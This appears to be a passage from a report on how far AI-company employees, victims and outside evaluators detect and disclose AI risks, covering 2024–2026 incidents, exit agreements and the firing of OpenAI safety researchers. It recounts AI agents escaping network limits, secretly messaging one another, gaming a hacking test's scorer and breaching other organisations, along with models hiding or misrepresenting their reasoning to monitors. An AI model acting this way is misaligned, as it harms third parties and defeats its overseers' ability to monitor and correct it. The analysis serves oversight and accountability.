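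Whistleblowers sometimes have poor motives. Dyck and colleagues describe a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy who tried to profit from what he knew, first by betting against the company's shares and then by seeking payment from a short seller and a newspaper. Of the employees whose identity was public, 29% were involved in wrongful dismissal suits. The researchers could not tell whether these people had lost their jobs for raising the problem internally or had spoken out in revenge for losing them. In 35% of cases, a wish to avoid their own legal liability seems to have played a part.

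A selfish motive justifies checking a report carefully but not ignoring it, since a disgruntled employee can hand over a genuine document. Some motives are more common in AI than in accounting. A researcher may believe so strongly that the technology is dangerous that he mistakes ordinary engineering problems for the start of a catastrophe, or he may be about to join a competitor. Employees who stay quiet have interests too. An engineer with a large shareholding in a company about to go public could lose more money from a safety scandal than most whistleblowers have ever won.

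## Who detected AI problems between 2024 and 2026

Fraud cases can only suggest how well AI employees detect danger. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems during training and testing, and these incidents are a more direct test. In the best documented one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the attack, which supports the claim that employees notice first. But they did not grasp how serious the signs were, and Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did.

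Employees had less of an advantage with products already in public use, which caused many of the best-known problems of 2024 and 2025. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024, almost eight months after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users complained, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later admitted that some of its expert testers had felt before release that the model was slightly off, though they had only that impression to report. It said it had released the update anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

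### Five cases and their delays

The models in the 2026 cases were mostly under test, where employees should have the clearest view. The table covers five cases. The Hugging Face dates come mainly from OpenAI's August 26 technical report. Anthropic's models breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions Meta's disclosure, and The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), reprinted by DT Next, mentions Google's.

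| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the company knew | When outsiders learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face noticed the attack; OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs around May 26 | July 20 | Public: July 16 (the attack) and July 21 (OpenAI's role). Government: July 21 at the latest | 9 days until OpenAI knew, 10 until it told the public |
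| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | Unclear | September 10 at the latest | Australian government: September 10. Public: September | 84 days until the government knew |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Unclear; Anthropic did not know at the time | July 30 at the latest | Public: July 30. Government: July 30 at the latest | Three to four months for a breach in April |
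| Meta | Unclear | Unclear; Meta did not know at the time | August 26 at the latest | Public and government: August 26 at the latest | Unknown |
| Google | Unclear | Unclear; Google did not know at the time | September 29 at the latest | Public and government: September 29 at the latest | Unknown |

These are only some of the cases. According to DT Next, OpenAI's systems alone hacked or tried to breach organisations in about a dozen incidents, and some of the targets were US government agency websites. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on September 9.

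The delays in the table include both the time a company takes to discover a problem and the time it then takes to tell anyone. In the Hugging Face case, nearly all of the delay came before discovery. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, told Hugging Face the same day and told the public the next. In that first public statement, OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report, which it published five weeks later.

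The 84 days in the Medicare case are harder to interpret. The Australian government apparently did not know that an AI agent had been in the portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, until OpenAI reported it. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' past activity over the summer and autumn and notifying the organisations affected. That review probably uncovered the Medicare access, in which case OpenAI did not know about it for most of the 84 days. If somebody at OpenAI knew in June, the delay was more serious, and an employee willing to speak could have shortened it considerably.

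Deadlines for reporting incidents shorten only the second part of the delay, after the developer discovers the incident. California allows 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, so a company that has not checked its logs has not missed the deadline. The law may not have covered these cases, since most of its definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but could not be sure because reporting such incidents was voluntary.

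Anthropic and Meta disclosed their breaches in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public, and Google disclosed its own after that. They probably searched their records because another company had been publicly embarrassed. If so, no employee or monitoring tool caught these breaches as they happened, and the companies could have found them sooner by looking.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

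On May 8 an OpenAI agent tried to get past its network restrictions during a training task that it could not complete without the internet. It failed, but by May 26 other agents had succeeded. Agents that were supposed to work separately had also begun leaving messages for one another on an internal system. Around that date an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's technical report. The attack on Hugging Face began 46 days later.

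On June 27 a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents taking a hacking test and found that they were using the internal system as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents kept using the system, so heavily that it failed late on July 4. After another alert the next day, responders found evidence that someone had gained administrator-level control of the system. They took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses and reported the flaw to the software's developer on July 6. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. On July 11 they began breaking into Hugging Face.

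People at OpenAI therefore knew that something was wrong 46, 14 and 6 days before the attack. Monitoring software alerted them on the second and third occasions. The Indian Express writes that the agents operated for two months without anyone realising what they were doing. That is true of the operation as a whole, but people had noticed parts of it.

OpenAI writes that when responders dealt with the July 5 compromise, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or its importance. A team had seen the board in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June, but, as at Boeing, each group knew only part of the problem, and they did not put the parts together.

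OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but says this is clear only in hindsight. That defence is partly convincing for May and June, because OpenAI describes models cheating on their tasks as a common problem in training and testing, and a team that stopped every run for that reason would finish few of them. It is much less convincing for July 5. Responders had evidence that day that an intruder had taken administrator-level control of one of the company's own systems, yet the same kind of test was running again two days later.

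OpenAI discovered almost by accident that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that AI agents had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Another automated alert on July 19 started an internal investigation at OpenAI. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files their agents had left behind and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked some of them because its attacker had stolen them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

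Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to help stop the attack two days after detecting it, according to The Wall Street Journal, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The Record reports that Hugging Face's security team had first tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work.

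Lists of who might detect AI risk, including the one in the previous section, tend to leave out victims. A victim with good security staff can detect an attack quickly, has good reason to publicise it, and owes the developer no confidentiality. But victims can notice a danger only once it has reached them. Many will also be less able to detect an attack than Hugging Face, whose engineers work with AI models every day. In the Medicare case, the victim apparently noticed nothing for 84 days.

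No public account describes an OpenAI employee reporting the early signs outside the company before July 16. It is unclear whether doing so would have helped. An employee who spoke up on June 28 could have said that agents were communicating in an unplanned way during a test and that the on-call staff had let the test continue, but a federal official would have had no power to stop it. Someone might have warned Hugging Face, but only by guessing that it was the target. In May, OpenAI's agents had already used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face's site, though OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. The company disclosed the May activity on August 26, 92 days after the main episode of that activity.

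### METR's investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what its agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt was from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. After a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, each in a supposedly separate environment, had used the unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, the agents found a general way to cheat on their hacking test within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept it.

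The 91-page report gave the public far more detail about the agents than OpenAI had. According to the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. So outside evaluators with access can establish facts that a company has not published, and do so within days. But these evaluators got access only after the harm, and OpenAI decided how much they got.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, and Greenblatt gives the same dates. Redwood's page for the full report gives a longer period, June 26 to July 13. Both periods exclude May, when the internal team first saw the messages. The investigation also covered the agents' conduct, so it could not establish which employees had known what, or whom they had told. The public depends on OpenAI's own report and its staff for that information. Two of the three safety researchers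 OpenAI dismissed in October had worked on its Hugging Face investigation.

The investigation also showed a weakness in relying on software to detect problems. METR used AI models to help analyse what the agents had written, and the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed them. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous". This may be partly because the models were similar to the ones under investigation. An AI monitor that accepts an agent's explanation of its own behaviour could miss the cases that matter most, so a person would have to check its conclusions.

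METR had published a general warning before the attack. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied their most capable internal models and much non-public information. The report did not predict which company would next lose control of its agents, or when.

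On September 25, after METR and OpenAI had both reported on the Hugging Face attack, a separate group of engineers and researchers published further findings, including that OpenAI's agents had tried to send messages to Anthropic's Claude. By then more than ten weeks had passed, and at least three groups had gone through the evidence.

### The warnings about monitoring at OpenAI

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times, which saw messages from the exchange, reported on September 29 that executives had told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said that the company added no security measures in response. According to the full article in DT Next, others had raised similar concerns for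 months and had asked about weaknesses in the kind of software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. The employees said that each time, the company dismissed the questions or acted too slowly.

The two employees' warning was specific enough that anyone with access to OpenAI's systems could have checked it by listing the tests under way and seeing which had monitoring. OpenAI's technical report has since largely answered whether the employees were right. One of its headings states that guardrails the company uses in production "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". So OpenAI already had suitable monitoring for its commercial products but was not using it on hacking tests of an unreleased model.

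The emails did not predict that agents would attack another company. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack unless people had also been readier to act on alerts. The June 27 alert worked as intended, but the people who received it let the test continue. It is hard to say how far ahead of events the two employees were, because the Times says only that the emails were sent "months before", which could be before or after the internal team noticed the message board in May.

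The article is weaker for relying on anonymous sources, and the Times discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the reporters saw the messages, and the article includes no denial that the exchange took place. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He also said OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some of its AI development.

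Outsiders also found security problems at OpenAI. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI they had used an Anthropic model to help find a way into its systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, but later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy risks, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. The report languished until one of the foundation's analysts, Patrick Wardle, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly.

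These researchers could detect weaknesses in OpenAI's security from outside, but only an insider could tell whether the company was monitoring a model in testing. Insiders and outsiders say OpenAI received their warnings in much the same way, which suggests that its main difficulty in 2026 was acting on warnings rather than getting them.

### A letter, a resignation and two dozen sources

Most of what AI employees said in public in 2026 was much less specific. In July, after OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the speed of AI development. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026), they are not asking for a slowdown now, although some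 press reports describe the letter as a call for one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, whom Infobae quotes via Fortune, says the signatories want to be able to pause if necessary.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Because company leaders signed it, the letter is not whistleblowing in the ordinary sense. It is useful as evidence of how common the worry is among people who can see the unreleased models. Employees do not usually join their chief executive in warning about their own company's products. But like the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, it does not identify a particular danger in a particular system, so an official who wanted to act on it would not know which company to visit first.

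Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and had also been employed at OpenAI. In public posts, he wrote that the two companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". In an interview the next day, he cited incidents such as the Hugging Face attack as reasons for leaving and described a gradual emotional change that "eventually ... kind of snapped" (The New York Times, reprinted in The Irish Times).

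Coxon's reported reasons were based on public events. His inside experience helped him interpret them better, but he did not identify a hidden fact that an investigator could confirm. His colleagues did not treat what he said as news either. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat, and another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public.

Others followed him. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the odds of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years at more than 10%. Julie Steele, who does similar work at OpenAI, wanted AI companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI "will kill us all". Former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. No test could confirm or refute an estimate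 like Hubinger's any time soon, so readers have to judge it by his expertise and arguments.

Executives seem to have responded more to general alarm than to specific warnings. The two OpenAI employees who wrote privately about monitoring received a reply about the schedule. Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly agreed. Amodei may have been planning the essay anyway, and by then both companies had to answer for a string of embarrassing incidents. But Coxon had also made his warning in public, so executives could not handle it privately.

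On November 24, the news site Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

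The sources said that models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. An evaluator with access to the models could in principle test both claims. But Mills does not say which model behaved this way, in which test or on what date, so an outsider could not check the claims without the companies' cooperation. The sources are also anonymous, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out about the employees who feared that executives would put profits first.

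Agreement among two dozen sources is stronger evidence if they reached their views separately. The Irish Times describes AI researchers at several companies discussing the risks in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Reports from ten people who had each watched a different test go wrong would be far more worrying than reports from ten who had heard about the same alarming test from the same colleague, which would show little more than that the story had spread.

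The companies disputed little of it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Six days earlier, according to Infobae, OpenAI had said it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow more security work.

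Anthropic's answer is relevant to a debate among staff at both companies over whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only in-house. Users, independent researchers and competitors would then have no access to the most dangerous systems, and several of today's outside detectors would have nothing to examine. Whatever its merits for safety, the policy would make the public more dependent on employees. After the article appeared, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly. A congressional hearing at which they named the models and the tests would be more useful than another anonymous report.

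### Warnings that leave no trace

The public record contains mostly warnings that somebody ignored. Suppose employees at a company make 100 serious warnings in a year and managers act properly on 80 of them. Four of the other 20 precede a public incident, and reporters then find the emails. Every warning the public hears about will be one that managers dismissed, even though they heeded 80 of the 100. Newspapers would print similar stories if managers had heeded only 10. The emails about monitoring are good evidence that OpenAI mishandled that warning, but they reveal little about how it treats warnings in general.

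A few of the warnings that companies heed become public. On September 28 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. Outsiders learned of this because they were expecting the model. When a researcher persuades a manager to postpone an experiment that nobody outside the company has heard of, the company usually has nothing to announce. Employees may therefore prevent more harm than the case reports show, which is probably the strongest argument against concluding from the events of 2026 that their warnings are useless.

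Concerns that employees never raised are also missing from the record. An engineer who notices something strange but decides it is probably harmless leaves no email for a reporter to find, and neither does one who understands the danger but is afraid to mention it. OpenAI's technical report says that an internal team observed the agents' messages in May, but it does not say whether anyone on the team wanted to stop the training and kept quiet.

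The record also omits mistaken warnings. If an employee wrote to executives in 2025 that a test would end in disaster, and it didn't, newspapers would have no reason to publish the email. Without a count of mistaken warnings, nobody can say what share of employees' warnings prove right, which an official would want to know when deciding how seriously to take the next one.

Someone with access to a company's internal records could do better if those records included every concern staff raised over a year or two, what managers did about each, and what happened afterwards, even if nothing did. METR has asked AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. That would produce a much better count of incidents, but to count the warnings as well, companies would also have to log what their employees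 told them and let an outsider read it.

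## What keeps AI employees from reporting

Fear keeps some AI employees from giving warnings, so even a complete log of warnings would leave some concerns out. In 2024 the fear had an obvious source, because under OpenAI's exit agreements people could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI has since dropped those terms, but its employees now have a less definite worry. In autumn 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers without saying publicly exactly what they had done, so their colleagues have to guess which conversations are safe.

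### OpenAI's exit agreements

A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and reveals no secrets. Departing employees sometimes accept a non-disparagement agreement in return for severance pay, but OpenAI's departing employees were told they could lose vested equity, which they already owned, if they didn't sign one.

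Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Some employees had only a week to sign. OpenAI also claimed the right to exclude former employees from the share sales it organised. Shares in a private company are hard to sell any other way, so someone who was excluded could own valuable shares and be unable to sell them.

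Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, and he said he had given up his equity to be free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He told The New York Times that the equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After the Vox article, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents with similar provisions and Altman's signature. The same month, OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements and promised not to cancel vested equity, so Kokotajlo could keep his.

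Altman's point that OpenAI never used the provision is a weak defence, because a threat can keep employees quiet without being carried out. If an employee with $1.7 million in vested equity sees a 10% chance of losing it by speaking out, her expected loss is $170,000, and she usually has nothing to gain.

Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022, before a joint safety board had approved it. Under OpenAI's standard exit terms, he would have risked his savings by disclosing this. An investigator could check the claim by comparing the dates of the test and the approval. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited the episode when they asked OpenAI how it protected whistleblowers, according to a Verge article reposted by CapEdge.

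Like OpenAI, Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms in some past agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns. Meta went further, using an arbitration clause in former policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams's contract to stop her promoting her published book about the company, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. At a public event months later, she would not answer when the conversation turned to Facebook.

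### What the "Right to Warn" letter asked for

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted staff to be able to raise concerns internally and publicly without fear of retaliation, according to an Associated Press report in The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because these focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. "Some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation," they wrote, as quoted by The Verge Today. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

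The letter made four requests:

1. Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
2. They should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They should let employees criticise them in public, provided that the employees protect trade secrets.
4. They should not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

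OpenAI has largely met the first request, and for a time it also tolerated a good deal of public criticism. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at the company, posted that he was unhappy with much of what it did and very happy to be allowed to say so.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other processes had failed. An employee whose manager had listened carefully and disagreed might count that as a failure. The signatories partly answered this objection by agreeing that people should first try an adequate anonymous process where one exists, though in 2024 they did not think one did.

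### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements. They relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. Under the rule, nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such a communication breaks the rule.

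The SEC can bring a case over the wording of an agreement alone. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no one the warning had stopped from reporting. In 2023 it fined a private energy company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award. OpenAI's private status alone did not exempt it from the SEC's whistleblower protection rule.

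The Washington Post reported that the whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of making employees waive their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. Those terms, if OpenAI's contracts contained them, closely resembled the ones the SEC had fined Monolith and KBR for using. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure paperwork.

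After the complaint, Senator Chuck Grassley asked Altman in August 2024 for records of changes to the agreements, employees' requests to make disclosures and any SEC investigations, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, thought that separate requests from senators were "not sufficient" to undo the agreements' chilling effect, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI*. His scepticism makes sense, since people who have believed for years that they must not talk may not notice a quiet change to an agreement template. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024.

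The SEC announced no case against OpenAI over the agreements in the following year. It generally doesn't comment on investigations or announce when it closes one, so its silence doesn't show whether it found the allegations baseless. The whistleblowers and their supporters still got much of what they wanted, mainly through embarrassing press coverage and pressure from senators.

Even a successful case would have had a narrow effect, because Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. The rule does not help an engineer who wants to tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that a model can evade its monitors, unless the company has also misled investors about it.

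### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The newspaper's fullest account of what happened, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, starts with a technical argument.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought and read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't, as OpenAI's staff did when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper that argued for preserving researchers' ability to do this, and Wang was a co-author. By summer 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less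 of their reasoning.

Greenblatt, who was still at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal asking companies to avoid these designs. Balesni shared it with about two dozen OpenAI colleagues, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August, Balesni and others wrote a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

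Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. He argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak messaged Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help with the investigation, on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

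On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers, among others, to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired the three in simultaneous meetings.

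OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they did so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ). OpenAI's research leaders wrote in an October 9 statement of "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had just published (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They added that OpenAI never dismisses anyone for raising concerns and that they would not discuss individual cases. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026).

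The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for being fired and put nothing in writing. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which seems to conflict with the reason Wang says she was given. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt denies being the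 source of the leak.

### Were the dismissals retaliation?

Critics of OpenAI point out that the reasons were weak and did not match. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks they were probably a pretext. But the reasons would naturally differ if the three had done different things, and a company may have sound legal grounds for saying little about former employees. The better evidence for the researchers is that OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, and that Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI should have a record of that permission if he had it.

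On the other side, OpenAI had tolerated blunt criticism from these same people. Balesni had posted, as an OpenAI employee, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and a company that wanted to punish dissent could have acted then. But that post revealed no secrets, whereas the dispute over the chain of thought concerned model designs that OpenAI guards closely. The company could have tolerated the posts and still wanted the campaign about designs to stop.

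Because the messages were set to disappear, OpenAI may be unable to show what they contained, and the researchers may be unable to show that they were harmless. Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice common throughout Silicon Valley. OpenAI says that it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. In their letter, the researchers wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Everyday practice at OpenAI may have become looser than its written rules, in which case both sides could be telling the truth about what happened while disagreeing about whether it deserved dismissal.

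The public evidence does not settle whether the dismissals were retaliation, but they can frighten other employees either way. Staff would have known what to avoid if OpenAI had announced a specific offence, such as selling a model, but they heard only "breach of trust". A cautious employee therefore has to avoid everything the three are known to have done, including talking to METR and circulating a proposal that executives may dislike. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but at least some employees probably feel that way.

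The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's leaders said they strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI could publish such rules with very little effort and without revealing anything about the three cases.

### What Congress and the outside evaluators can do

On October 29, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The lawmakers wrote that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter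 from Casar had not mentioned the two employees who warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack.

Casar's letter gave OpenAI until November 13 to answer 11 sets of questions. OpenAI has apparently not published its answers, and the researchers have apparently not sued. The letter could not compel a reply, but Democrats will control House committees from January 2027 and could then issue subpoenas. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week of the dismissals, but over cybersecurity incidents.

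Embedded evaluators might give frightened employees someone to talk to. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess its safety from inside the company. But Apollo's terms limit this outlet. Its evaluators may discuss confidential matters only with staff whom OpenAI has authorised, and formal conversations must go on record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

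The last restriction is reasonable because it keeps evaluators from publishing office gossip as fact. But an employee with bad news would have to give it on the record, to someone who might then need the company to confirm it. Wang fears that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on" (quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*).

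Evaluators most need help from employees when they can see little for themselves. In December, Apollo's research head, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had limited the whole evaluation to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. An employee who knew of a problem in another part of the training could tell Apollo what to ask for, but might be afraid to.

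### Earlier cases

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first people pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances. In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. What they had allegedly leaked was unclear at the time, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the leak was a pretext and that he was fired for taking security concerns to the board. He also said OpenAI had told him exactly which action it was firing him for, so his case gave colleagues somewhat more information than the 2026 dismissals did.

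Other OpenAI employees shared Aschenbrenner's worry about security. *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, a UA.News article citing NDTV, reports that staff had warned management and the board about weak internal security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They feared that foreign governments could too easily access the company's code. The report makes his concern more credible but does not show why OpenAI fired him.

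In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Demand Progress, the Wall Street Journal reported that she had warned that the feature would harm users and that safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She told the Journal the accusation was false.

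When a company dismisses a safety executive who has raised a warning, the timing alone is weak evidence that the warning caused the dismissal. A safety executive's job is to raise objections, so nearly any dismissal of one will come after a warning. Better evidence would be a comparison of how often a company dismisses staff who have raised serious concerns and how often it dismisses similar staff who have not, but only the companies have those figures.

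### How many employees stay silent

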